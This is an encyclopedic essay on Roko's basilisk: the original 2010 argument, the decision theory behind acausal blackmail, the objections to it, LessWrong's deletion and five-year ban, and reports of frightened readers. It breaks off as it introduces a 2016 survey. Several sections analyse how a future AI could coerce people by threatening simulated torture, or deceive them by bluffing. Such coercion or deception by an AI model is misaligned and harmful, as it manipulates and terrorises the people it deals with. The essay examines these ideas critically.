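# Roko's basilisk: its public reception and its lessons for discussing punishment scenarios

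## The thought experiment and the main objections to it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence (AI) that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did not help to create it. A user called Roko posted the argument on 23 July 2010 to LessWrong, a discussion forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. The basilisk of legend is a reptile that kills with a glance, and the name suits the argument because learning about Roko's AI supposedly puts a person at risk of punishment.

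Commenters on the forum mostly rejected the reasoning, and Yudkowsky, who deleted the post within hours, has since written that as far as he knows the argument does not work. The thought experiment became famous anyway, and Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) still describes it as popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists". People who bring it up today are usually arguing about what it reveals about these groups, and many of them have in mind a different argument from Roko's.

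### What Roko wrote

The post was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Roko had described this burden the day before in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), which argued that markets pay people for being useful to others but charity has no equivalent. Someone who gives away most of their income takes it from a few people who notice (a partner, children, friends) and spreads it over billions who don't, so the few retaliate. Roko's evidence was largely personal. Family and friends had grown colder toward Roko, and the partner of someone important in the field of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) had pressed that person to do less work on it.

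The next day's post added a second, opposing pressure on the same people. The LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk* and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* both preserve its central passage. RationalWiki, a volunteer-written wiki that criticises pseudoscience, has the longer account, which is openly hostile to LessWrong.

The thought experiment begins with someone building a benevolent superintelligent AI. At the time, the goal under discussion for such an AI was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. About 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI could save many of them, so building it even a day sooner would be very valuable. The people who can speed this up are those who understand existential risk and have money to give, and they would give more if they expected to suffer for holding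 back. The AI might therefore, Roko wrote, "have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than all of their disposable income.

The AI punishes because it is benevolent, at least by a calculation in which a few people suffer so that far more can live. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

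The few people threatened with a "living hell" are, oddly, those already working or donating to reduce existential risk, perhaps the less generous half of them. People who had ignored the subject would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty". Anyone who took the threat seriously and gave more because of it would be in an even worse position, since they would have shown that threats worked on them.

Roko's proposed way out was to buy a lottery ticket. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so a person who buys a ticket wins in at least one branch. If the buyer has resolved to give all winnings to AI research, the winning copy donates a large sum, and Roko proposed that this should count as keeping the bargain. The other copies keep their savings and their partners. A commenter asked whether Roko was really doing this,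 and Roko answered "sure". The plan looks weak even on its own terms, because lotteries pay out less than they take in. An AI that adds up its gains across all the branches would have received more if the buyer had donated the price of the ticket.

Roko's post was an argument against the plan of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, not a fundraising appeal. The institute was the organisation behind LessWrong and aimed to bring about a safe superintelligence, and Roko was an intern there at the time. Roko argued that nobody should build an AI with humanity's extrapolated values if it would torture its own supporters, and in the comments asked for a different goal "that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". Another user objected that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob to the institute's gates than bring in money, and Roko sided with the mob.

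### Why a future AI would bother

By the time the AI exists, potential donors have already given or not given, so it seems to have no reason to punish them. Roko's explanation of why it might do so anyway drew on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, and in particular on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

A predictor who is almost never wrong sets out two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. You choose after the boxes have been filled. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, ranks actions by what they cause. It recommends taking both boxes because your choice can't change what is in them. People who reason this way nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with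 $1 million. With these amounts, taking only the opaque box pays more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, has an agent choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside the head of anyone who predicts it. Such an agent takes one box. It also does well in a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Suppose two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Two causal reasoners defect and collect a dollar each. Two timeless reasoners who know this about each other cooperate and collect ten. (The theory was less finished than its name suggests. RationalWiki's editors point out that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on it put off the formal statement of the algorithm.)

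A closely related idea is acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by each predicting what the other will do. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, explains that the trade is called acausal because no information passes between the parties, and each bargains with a model of the other. The idea also appears in work unrelated to the basilisk. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld argues that people who care about what happens in distant civilisations could cooperate this way with some of their inhabitants. He takes the underlying principle from Douglas Hofstadter, who named it superrationality.

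If agents can trade like this, perhaps they can also threaten each other like this. The LessWrong wiki reconstructs Roko's reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob, of whom Bob comes into existence later. Bob's program does things that Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things that she dislikes if she didn't. Alice has read the program and is certain that someone will eventually run it, so the threat affects her before Bob exists. It is called an acausal threat because it works only if its target predicts it. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would be harmless, because Alice could see from his code that he would never waste resources responding to a choice she had already made. Roko put the donors in Alice's place and the benevolent AI in Bob's. Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, had already posted about "acausal blackmail" that March, after a workshop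 at which Yudkowsky described it.

### The version most people know

Popular retellings have generally made the AI malevolent and its victims everyone who has heard of it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents a choice between helping to build a being that makes humanity obsolete and risking eternal punishment from it. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, however, quotes Roko's key sentences and keeps the AI on humanity's side. The change also appears on LessWrong. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post there that defends the threat against its critics, replaces coherent extrapolated volition with a simple drive to exist in as many possible worlds as the AI can. Its author believes that most LessWrong users now understand the basilisk in roughly this sense.

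The difference matters because some objections apply to only one of the two. Yudkowsky's quickest answer to Roko was that torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values, so an AI acting on humanity's considered wishes would not use them. He added that if he ever expected a design to behave that way, he would build a different one. This answers the worry about a benevolent AI fairly well, unless one shares Roko's suspicion that utilitarian calculations would override those values. It does not address an AI that never cared about people.

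The malevolent version has its own problem, since nobody wants to build a malevolent AI. Roko's donors already wanted a superintelligence that would look after humanity, so the threat only had to make them give more. In the popular story, fear has to be the only motive. The novelist Charles Stross raises another objection, which applies to both versions. He argues that if the final AI grows out of a simpler "seed" program that repeatedly improves itself, people alive today are only its remote ancestors, and blaming them for its late arrival is like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee him.

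An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as the specifications of a dangerous technology. Yudkowsky treated Roko's post as a potential information hazard. If the argument is unsound, the post was not one in the strict sense, because it contained no true information of the relevant kind, but forum users also apply the term to ideas that merely frighten people. "Basilisk" in this sense comes from David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", about an image that destroys the minds of those who see it. In the original comments, one LessWrong user noticed the post's resemblance to the story, and another user coined "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

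A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed. Roko's scenario as written hardly qualifies, since the AI punishes only some of a small group of donors. It would become an s-risk if the AI ran vast numbers of tormented copies, or if threats between powerful agents became routine. People who work on s-risks have reason to study threats between powerful agents whatever they think of Roko's scenario.

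### Does the threat hold together?

Commenters in 2010 objected that the punishment would come too late to benefit the AI. Yudkowsky restated this objection in a 2014 Reddit thread, saying that carrying out a threat after the fact uses up resources and cannot improve the past. But he added that the objection depends on causal decision theory. Anyone who thinks it is rational to cooperate with a copy of oneself has already rejected the principle behind the objection. An AI that reasons timelessly could punish people because being the kind of AI that does so is what led donors to give.

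The LessWrong user Tailcalled raised a better form of the objection in response to *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*. An AI that starts out as a causal reasoner may have reason to turn itself into an agent that keeps acausal bargains, but only bargains that begin after the change. It would have no reason to carry out a threat against people who made their choices before it existed. The author replied that this is right only if benefits are counted causally, and that an AI which counted every world where its reasoning takes place would conclude otherwise. That may be so, but such an AI would already have to reason timelessly about the past, and whether it would do so is the point in dispute. The objection therefore rules out the threat for some possible AIs but not for others, and nobody knows which decision theory a superintelligence would follow.

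A harder problem for the argument is that Alice had read Bob's code, while no living person has read the code of a superintelligence. RationalWiki's editors compare a person trying to model one to an ant trying to model a human. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "there is literally nobody on Earth, including me, who has the knowledge needed" to become a target, even by trying. He also wrote that if people could not check the AI's intentions, its best outcome would be for them to believe in the punishment, hand over the money, and never learn that it had no intention of spending anything on torture. The threat would be real rather than a bluff only if the donor could fully verify what the AI would do.

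Even if the donor needs to know only one fact about the program, a donor in 2010 had only a forum post as evidence for it. People can pay taxes without understanding how the tax office works, and the chooser in Newcomb's problem can rely on the predictor without knowing its method, because both have track records. The donor would also feel the same fear whether or not the eventual AI turned out to be a torturer, so the AI cannot change that fear through its decision and has nothing to gain by deciding to torture.

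*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* also replies to this objection. It suggests that the argument is simple enough that a human and an AI could each work through it and reach the same answer, and it points to the many people who stay frightened after reading all the rebuttals. Their distress is real, but it is evidence about how people react to the idea and very weak evidence about what any AI will do. This objection seems the most damaging of all, and it counts equally against the benevolent and the malevolent AI.

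Another objection concerns whom the AI would be punishing. It might be built centuries after the donor's death, in which case it would have to torture a simulated copy. RationalWiki's editors doubt that it could make one, because the information needed to rebuild a particular person would be gone. They also doubt that the donor should care. Yudkowsky holds that a person is a pattern of information, so an accurate copy of a person is that person. Someone who rejects that view can regard the copy as a stranger and ignore the threat, and an AI that foresaw this would have no reason to carry it out.

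The defence that the AI could punish only a copy of the donor is weaker than it looks. The donor might still be alive when the AI arrives, and Roko's line about a "living hell" for *current* donors reads naturally that way. Many people would pay to spare a stranger from torture, and they would have more reason to spare a copy with all their memories. A good enough copy would also not know it was a copy, so the person reading the argument can't be certain of being the original. Armstrong made this last point in February 2010, in a post titled "The AI in a box boxes you", but Roko did not use it.

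### Ignoring the threat

Yudkowsky's first response to Roko, in the angry comment that came with the deletion, included the advice to "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". A threat is meant to change behaviour, so a rational agent has no reason to threaten someone whose behaviour will not change.

A small example shows how far this goes. Say that it is worth 5 units to the AI if its target yields, that carrying out a punishment costs it 1 unit, and that the target yields with probability *q*. The AI adopts a policy of punishing everyone who refuses. With probability *q* it gains 5, and with probability 1 − *q* it pays 1, so on average the policy brings in

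5*q* − (1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 1.

This is above zero only if *q* exceeds 1/6. Against someone who always ignores threats, *q* is 0 and the AI loses 1 unit every time. The last column below shows the return to an AI that inspires the same belief but then punishes nobody.

| Chance that the target yields (*q*) | Average return from really punishing | Average return from bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
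| 1/10 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

Bluffing is better than carrying out the threat in every row except the last, where nobody refuses and the two have the same result. These numbers illustrate Yudkowsky's point about the unverifiable threat.

The target doesn't have to refuse every time, either. Yudkowsky discussed a similar case in a comment that concerned agents racing to commit themselves first, not the basilisk. Two people are to divide $10, and one demands $6, threatening to leave both with nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly under 5/6, so that the person making the demand gets on average slightly less than the $5 he considers fair. In the example above, the AI would likewise do better to leave a target alone if that person yields less than one time in six.

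The example leaves out a good deal, some of which favours the AI. A superintelligence might lose very little by punishing. The policy benefits the AI if *q* exceeds the loss from punishing divided by the sum of that loss and the gain, so if the AI loses 0.01 units per punishment instead of 1, only about one target in 500 needs to yield. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that the AI could reduce its losses further by punishing in only a small, randomly chosen share of possible worlds, though this would presumably also make the threat less frightening. The threshold never falls to zero, so punishing a committed refuser remains a loss, but that loss can become trivial.

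Other omissions make the threat look more worthwhile for the AI than it is. The example attributes every unit the AI receives to the threat, but some donors would have given anyway. If one in ten people would have, the threshold rises from 1/6 to 1/4. The example also leaves out people who respond to the threat as Roko did, by trying to stop the project.

The biggest simplification is that there is only one target. Suppose 100 people know the argument, of whom 20 would yield and 80 would refuse. An AI that cannot tell them apart gains 100 units from the first group and uses 80 to punish the second, so a blanket policy leaves it 20 units ahead, and the 80 suffer despite their resolve. Refusing protects an individual only if the AI can recognise a refuser, or if refusers are common enough to make the policy a net loss for the AI. RationalWiki's editors reply that an AI that can't predict whether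 you would refuse does not know you well enough to build a copy that counts as you. This answer works for people who die before the AI arrives, but is less help to those still alive.

The LessWrong wiki recommends a credible commitment never to give in to blackmail, but it is unclear whether people can keep such a commitment. The wiki also concedes that nobody had formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail or shown which decision theories would be vulnerable to it. Some frightened readers worry that it is too late for them because they met the argument before committing themselves to anything. It is hard to see why that should matter, since the AI in the example benefits only from money. Someone who spent a month in terror but sent no money has, for the AI's purposes, refused.

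### Rival AIs and Pascal's wager

Yudkowsky also said in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI that would torture people who *did* help to build the basilisk, or who gave in to threats. If the two AIs are about equally likely, a donor who obeys one risks punishment by the other, so it makes sense to disregard both. Yudkowsky also hoped that a friendly AI would make blackmail unprofitable for everyone else.

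*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that the possibilities are not symmetrical. It argues that the basilisk deserves more attention than a demon picked at random because it would arise on Earth, perhaps within decades, from the work of people who have heard the argument. It adds that if rival AIs are clever enough to compete acausally, they should also be clever enough to reach an agreement instead of issuing contradictory threats. Both points have some merit, but neither establishes the conclusion. Even if a superintelligence will probably appear on Earth, that is no reason to expect one that tortures people who didn't help create it rather than one that tortures people who did. And if rival AIs reached an agreement, they might well agree not to threaten humans at all. Roko's original version was less open to these objections because it concerned the goal that a real organisation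 was discussing for its own AI. Later versions lack that connection, so they give very little reason to single out the basilisk from other imagined threats.

The basilisk resembles Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that one should live as a believer because the sacrifice is finite and the possible reward infinite, however unlikely it is that God exists. The usual refutation is that there are many possible gods, some of whom may dislike people who believe for the sake of a bet. Roko conceded in 2020 that the basilisk has the same flaw. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article, takes the religious parallel further by treating thought experiments of this type as implicit religion.

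The stakes differ, however, because Roko's punishment is enormous but finite, and the only reward for obedience is to escape it. This makes the basilisk closer to what Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a small sum and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of its being real appears to justify paying. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) illustrates this with an AI that wants only paperclips and surrenders resources over a one-in-a-trillion chance that someone will eradicate paperclips across the cosmos. Roko's own estimate was much higher. Some months after the deletion, while expressing regret about the harm such ideas might do, Roko put the probability at around 1 in 500, which is high enough to worry about in the ordinary way and has to be judged against the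 objections above. Unlike Pascal's God, whose existence doesn't depend on how anyone bets, the basilisk needs people to build it, and it has a motive to punish only if enough of them would give in.

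## The deletion and ban on LessWrong, 2010 to 2015

Yudkowsky's first reply to Roko began "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He then told Roko, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail people, saying that only such thinking could give the superintelligences a motive to carry out the threat. He deleted the post and all the discussion beneath it within four hours, according to RationalWiki's *Roko’s basilisk*.

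He left a notice saying that the post had done "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this was reason enough to remove it "even if all issues discussed failed to be true, which is hopefully the case". He told users to stop discussing the subject and said he would delete any comment that brought it up.

The deleted comments included many refutations of Roko's argument. Roko, until then a prolific and respected contributor, left the site and deleted everything else posted under that name. People who discovered LessWrong that autumn could not read the argument or the replies, but might come across references to "the Forbidden Post".

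### The protests of December 2010

The biggest row came more than four months later, under a post about something else. *Best career models for doing research?* (2010) asked whether a person could do useful research while living off part-time journalism. Among the replies, people began talking about the deleted post, and one of them revealed that a comment of theirs on the subject had disappeared for everyone else while still showing up on their own screen. The comment had even included a request to be told if it went too far. "Even the people being censored don't know it", another user wrote, and called this creepy. (A third doubted that anyone had designed the software to work that way.)

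The most extreme protester was a user called waitingforgodel, who had promised to increase existential risk by 0.0001% every time LessWrong censored a post or comment. About seven weeks after making that promise, on 10 December 2010, waitingforgodel posted *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, which said that Yudkowsky had deleted something that day and that the increase had followed 20 minutes later. The method was to send emails, and perhaps make some phone calls, to interest American conservatives in a law they would probably like. Waitingforgodel thought the law would make the first superintelligence more likely to be dangerous.

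Other users did the arithmetic. The figure of 0.0001% is one in a million, and there were about 6.79 billion people alive, so taken at face value each deletion would cost

0.000001 × 6,790,000,000 = 6,790

lives on average, without counting future generations. One user who had been voting for waitingforgodel's complaints about censorship withdrew that support, and remarked that the traditional way to get back at censors is to spread what they have censored. Another pointed out that there is a big gap between emailing a blogger and raising the risk of extinction by one in a million. That seems right to me-too levels of obviousness: nobody can know the effect of an email to six decimal places.

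*All of waitingforgodel's Comments + Replies* shows that the figure was based on a mistake. To cancel out Yudkowsky's motive, waitingforgodel had chosen a number that he was believed to have given for how much the original deletion reduced risk. When someone asked for a citation, waitingforgodel checked saved copies of the deleted discussion and conceded that the number had come from another commenter, not Yudkowsky.

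Like Roko's hypothetical AI, but on a small scale, Waitingforgodel announced a punishment in advance to change someone's behaviour. The reply was that the Singularity Institute "does not negotiate with terrorists". Yudkowsky did not give way, consistent with his advice in July to ignore blackmail. The post containing the threat stayed up, but he moved it to a less prominent part of the site, and its score fell to −75.

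Some users welcomed the ban. One had never read Roko's post but had worked out roughly why Yudkowsky removed it, and was glad not to know more. A few who had read it wished they hadn't, while others thought it was silly and had forgotten the details.

Roko briefly returned for the argument and took Yudkowsky's side on the main point, writing that the post should not be public. Since its author agreed, Roko argued, removing it was an exercise of an author's right to retract something, not censorship. Waitingforgodel answered that the comments now disappearing belonged to other people. Roko also described the idea as a kind of virus, because people want to hear it and regret it as soon as they have. In the careers thread Roko sounded disillusioned, regarding five years spent learning about the future as a waste and wishing never to have followed the link that led to the subject. RationalWiki's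 editors report that Roko has since tried to leave LessWrong's ideas behind, although the basilisk still came up in the 2020 comparison with Pascal's wager.

The ban also made people suspicious of deletions that Yudkowsky had nothing to do with. That December, Roko deleted a new comment about how much the institute's supporters were prepared to sacrifice, after another user suggested privately that it wasn't helping Roko's cause. Waitingforgodel spent hours asking whether someone senior had ordered the removal, and then whether the institute would lie to its donors. Staff answered at length that it would not, though the co-founder's earlier deletion of one of Roko's posts may have made this harder.

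### How the ban ended

Moderators kept removing comments about the basilisk for several years, sometimes leaving pages where most entries read "comment deleted". Users who wanted to discuss it wrote about it cryptically. About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit, where he discussed the argument and tried to give it an obscene new name. RationalWiki's editors complain that he kept telling people there that they were wrong without explaining why.

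By late 2014 the ban had more or less lapsed. When the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk that November, LessWrong users discussed it openly in *Todays xkcd*, a thread of more than 200 comments. Yudkowsky had meanwhile posted a long attack on RationalWiki in Reddit's xkcd forum, and the moderators there deleted it for being antagonistic. A LessWrong user promptly linked to a saved copy. (The moderators later restored an edited version.)

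Yudkowsky was also still removing people from discussions himself. People in the same thread complained that he had thrown them out of a LessWrong group on Facebook months earlier, without warning or explanation, after they joined discussions of a critical article in Slate. He replied that he had removed everyone he saw making more than one stupid comment, and that people mocking the basilisk were only some of them.

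The ban formally ended on 5 October 2015, after a little over five years, when Rob Bensinger announced in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* that it was no longer in effect. LessWrong's wiki had just published its own page on the basilisk. Moderators could still delete particularly poor discussions.

### What Yudkowsky believed

Yudkowsky seems never to have said that Roko's argument was sound, though many people have taken the deletion as proof that he thought so. In December 2010, he wrote in the careers thread that the post "was, in fact, wrong" and that a correctly programmed friendly AI (his term for one that preserves human values) should not be a threat. He later wrote on Reddit that the probability of such an AI torturing people for not helping it was about zero, and that he had never claimed otherwise. The 2010 comment is better evidence because he made it well before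 journalists took an interest in the story.

Yudkowsky did think that some argument resembling Roko's might be dangerous. In his July reply, he called it obvious that people should ignore acausal blackmail, but he acknowledged that nobody had proved this formally, and he wanted people to avoid the subject until somebody did. One commenter in December couldn't see how to formally distinguish blackmail from other kinds of bargaining, and without that distinction the advice to accept good trades and refuse threats is hard to state precisely. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky still does not regard open discussion of acausal trade with superintelligences as provably safe.

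This is a much weaker belief than thinking that Roko was right. A chemistry teacher may be sure that a pupil's recipe for an explosive won't work and still not want the class to try to improve it.

By 2014 Yudkowsky was instead emphasising that people should not publish what they themselves believe to be harmful. In the Reddit comment that Bensinger quotes, he described his shock that somebody who thought they had invented an idea that would get people tortured had "promptly posted it to the public Internet". On this view, it doesn't matter whether the idea was sound. Someone who posts a parcel they believe to be a bomb has done something terrible even if it contains sand. He did not invent this argument afterwards, since the 2010 notice had already told users to show some common sense and not hurt people.

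It is less clear that Roko broke the rule. The post did speculate that an AI might be more inclined to punish people who had thought about being punished, but it also offered the lottery ticket as a way out, so Roko may have considered it a warning that came with a remedy. The rule also explains Yudkowsky's anger much better than it explains the ban. He could be angry at Roko for posting an idea Roko believed was dangerous, even if he knew it was harmless, but a harmless idea doesn't need a five-year ban. To justify the ban, he had to appeal to either the possibility of a dangerous variant or the distress of actual readers. He gave distress as the main reason in the notice, but didn't mention it in the explanation that Bensinger quotes.

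That explanation is also a little too favorable to Yudkowsky, who gave it. He wrote that he had failed to make clear that his yelling did not mean he agreed with Roko. But in July he had told Roko, in capitals, that thinking about blackmailers in detail is what gives them a motive, and it was natural to read this as a warning about a real danger. He has been blunter about removing the post, which he called "a huge mistake".

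### Should the post have come down?

Removing the post was more defensible than its later reputation suggests. Some readers were upset, nobody could yet prove that every version of the argument failed, and caution meant removing only one forum post. A website's owner is not a government, and Roko could have published the post elsewhere. One user pointed out that moving the discussion elsewhere might even have helped, because only people who knew LessWrong's esoteric ideas were likely to take the threat seriously. Readers also couldn't make an informed choice about whether to read the post, because if understanding an idea is what harms you, you can't assess the danger without exposing yourself to it. Roko's own agreement that the post should stay down strengthens the case for removing it.

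Another user put the argument as a dilemma: if the post was wrong, it did not deserve protection, and if it was right, no informed person would want to read it. But a wrong argument can be well worth keeping when rebuttals appear beneath it. The deletion removed those rebuttals along with the post, and the ban stopped people from writing them again. Anyone who had already read Roko's argument and was worried by it therefore had fewer places to find a rebuttal. That seems to me the most serious objection, because the ban was supposed to protect these very people.

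Yudkowsky also had a conflict of interest, because the plan for a benevolent AI that Roko had criticised was his own. Nothing suggests that he was trying to protect the plan from criticism, but outsiders had no way to check. A user in the careers thread argued that if a theory of friendly AI contained ideas that were dangerous to hear, that would be a sign the theory was on the wrong track. This would be a reason to discuss the problem, at least among the people working on it.

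Yudkowsky could have asked Roko privately to take the post down. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose work Roko had drawn on in garbled form, thought the deletion was well meant. But he wrote in December 2010 that it had clearly been a mistake, because it led more people to read about the idea, and that Yudkowsky recognised this. Another user understood Yudkowsky to mean only that a private request would have been better, not that he should have left the post alone. Such a request might well have succeeded, since Roko accepted the concern once someone had explained it in full.

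Yudkowsky could instead have left the post up and answered it. One participant in the xkcd thread thought he should have treated it as a teaching moment. In Bensinger's view, if a repaired version of the argument seemed plausible, Yudkowsky should not have berated Roko publicly, and if it did not, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real information hazards. Either way, it was a mistake to combine a public scolding with a long ban. Hiding the post for a few days, talking to Roko, and then publishing a calm rebuttal would have addressed most of the concerns on both sides.

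### Did the ban make the basilisk famous?

The usual account is that the deletion spread the idea through the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws more attention to it. If so, the effect was slow. RationalWiki's editors note that the name "Roko's basilisk" first appeared in Google's search trends towards the end of 2012, well over a year after a user coined it. In July 2012, the New York technology site Betabeat had mentioned that rationalists were still reluctant to speak of the basilisk. Slate's article, which brought it to a wide audience, appeared in July 2014, four years after the deletion.

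The search data can't rule out an earlier burst of curiosity, because nobody could have searched for the name before it existed, and a few hundred people looking for the deleted post would probably not show up on Google's charts. But any attention the deletion attracted in 2010 stayed mostly within a small circle, so something else must have spread the story more widely.

A comparison with another LessWrong post suggests that the deletion still contributed to the fame of Roko's post. Stuart Armstrong's post of February 2010, about an AI that threatens copies of its listener, is arguably more frightening. Nobody banned it, and few people outside the forum have heard of it. RationalWiki's editors, who have no wish to flatter LessWrong, say that users often posted silly extrapolations of the site's ideas, and that other users almost always voted them down and forgot them. One comparison doesn't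 prove much, and Roko's version also demanded money, which helped it get attention, but it seems likely that without the deletion his post would have been forgotten too.

*Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) gives a different explanation, which blames RationalWiki. It says RationalWiki ranked so high in Google's results that journalists looking up LessWrong found the basilisk there and put it in their articles, which gave later journalists more to cite. Users in the 2014 xkcd thread also noticed that RationalWiki's page came first in searches. The two explanations fit together quite well, since RationalWiki had so little competition partly because LessWrong had banned the subject. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote the page in response to emails from worried readers who could not discuss the basilisk on LessWrong.

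A few people have suspected that Yudkowsky wanted the publicity. One user in December 2010 gave this a 5% chance, and a commenter on Bensinger's post revived the theory in 2015, arguing that a clever person would have foreseen the result. Someone replied that angry, hurried people make bad decisions. That explanation is more ordinary and fits everything Yudkowsky has said about the episode.

Famous cases in which suppressing information backfired don't show how often it backfires. As another commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out, nobody hears about the cases in which it works. Reddit's software hides deleted comments without notifying the people who wrote them, and the same commenter reported that an automatic filter on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed.

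Systematic research avoids some of this problem. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied China's sudden block of Instagram in 2014, using records of millions of actions by social media users before and after it. They found that the block led millions of people to acquire software to get around censorship, and that many of them then joined other blocked sites and read political material they had not sought out before. They argue that people who abruptly lose something they use every day have a strong reason to learn how to get it back.

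Only part of this applies to LessWrong. Hardly anyone can have been in the habit of reading about Roko's AI, and people could read the deleted post without special software if they got a copy from someone who had saved it. But in both cases, the people affected knew exactly what had been removed and when. Yudkowsky deleted the post after it had been up for hours, and LessWrong's readers were used to arguing and knew how to keep a backup.

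## RationalWiki and the readers who were frightened

RationalWiki began in 2007 as a response to Conservapedia, an encyclopedia that a Christian conservative activist set up to counter what he saw as Wikipedia's liberal bias. David Gerard, who maintains its computer systems, joined RationalWiki a year later and has edited the site more than 30,000 times.

Gerard also posted more than 3,000 comments on LessWrong over a few years, starting in October 2010, according to *Reliable Sources* by the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains. Gerard's early RationalWiki article on LessWrong called Yudkowsky's work "very thought-provoking" and complained of a personality cult around him. TracingWoodgrains is a critic of Gerard and admits to not being disinterested, but quotes Gerard's posts extensively. In one, written shortly after the deletion, Gerard predicted that the basilisk "will be in every history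 of the site forever".

### How the article came about

RationalWiki first mentioned the basilisk in its article on LessWrong, and this mention prompted the emails from worried readers. By early 2013, Gerard was working on a separate article. The editor who started it, evidently Gerard, explained on LessWrong in 2014 that "individual email doesn't scale".

TracingWoodgrains suggests, less charitably, that Gerard wanted the basilisk to dominate coverage of the rationalist community and returned to the article hundreds of times to help this along. The emails explain why he started the article better than they explain the hundreds of edits. For example, the article lists television episodes that resemble the thought experiment, which doesn't help a frightened reader. But it also has a long and fairly kind section for worried readers, which invites them to ask for more help if it isn't enough.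 An editor who only wanted to embarrass LessWrong would have had little reason to write that section.

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* gets a good deal right. It explains that the AI was supposed to be benevolent, that Roko was criticising Yudkowsky's plan, and that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorses the argument. Its hostility is mostly in the framing. It advises readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer", and its opening presents the basilisk as a reason to fund AI development, although the article doesn't name anyone who used the argument to ask for money.

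The LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk* accuses RationalWiki of spreading the assumption that the ban existed because users accepted the argument. By 2021 RationalWiki's editors were making the subtler charge that LessWrong and Yudkowsky advocate "almost all of the premises that add up to it". This is true of several premises, such as the view that an accurate copy of you is you. But the argument depends most on the premise that a living person can know what a superintelligence will do, and Yudkowsky rejects that premise.

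In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users and former users, 1,590 people said where they had read Roko's argument. Of these, 314 named RationalWiki, almost as many as the 323 who named Roko's own post, and only 71 named a news article. These respondents were unusually likely to have seen the original post, so outsiders probably relied on RationalWiki even more.

### Reports of distress

The earliest report of harm comes from Roko, who wrote in 2010 that one person at the Singularity Institute had been worried enough about such punishment to have terrible nightmares. That person, who wished to remain anonymous, had the nightmares before Roko wrote the post, so the post can't have caused them. Yudkowsky's deletion notice separately referred to psychological damage to readers, but did not describe the damage or give the number of readers affected.

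Later accounts were more dramatic. The New York *Observer* reported a rumour that one reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. Wikipedia for a time referred to more than one breakdown, although none of the three sources it cited supported this. Slate reported in 2014 that several users had nightmares and had come close to breaking down. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post from July 2026, still relies on Slate's account. Nobody seems to have published a first-hand description of a breakdown.

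There is better evidence of milder distress. RationalWiki's editors don't say how many emails they received, but they describe people who were severely distressed even though they knew the idea was silly. They also mention LessWrong users who tried to work out how to erase all traces of themselves so that no future AI could reconstruct them.

Such fears outlasted the ban. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reported in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) that the site's moderators hear about once a month from a new user who is frightened of the basilisk or a similar threat. One person who replied had been thinking about the subject for about ten months and felt stuck.

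In *How do people stop spiraling about Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong user describes dread that prevents sleep on some nights. Expecting ridicule, the user opened a second account to ask for advice and wondered what an ordinary person with no influence over AI should do. Roko's original threat would not have covered such a person, but the popular version does, so it gives many more people a reason to be afraid.

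Some people get over the fear. A LessWrong user who had been "pretty freaked out" by similar ideas in 2013 later said they were mostly past it, and another wrote that people eventually come to terms with such risks.

No clinical research on distress caused by the basilisk appears to exist, although a case report might. The closest academic work is Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, which is about religion and does not measure anyone's health. So nobody can say how common serious distress is, how long it usually lasts, or whether the people affected would otherwise have worried just as much about something else.

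### The 2016 survey

The only substantial figures come from the 2016 survey, which had 3,083 respondents. Its organiser included a whole section on the basilisk because they thought one or two questions would leave too much room for speculation. The three main questions were as follows.

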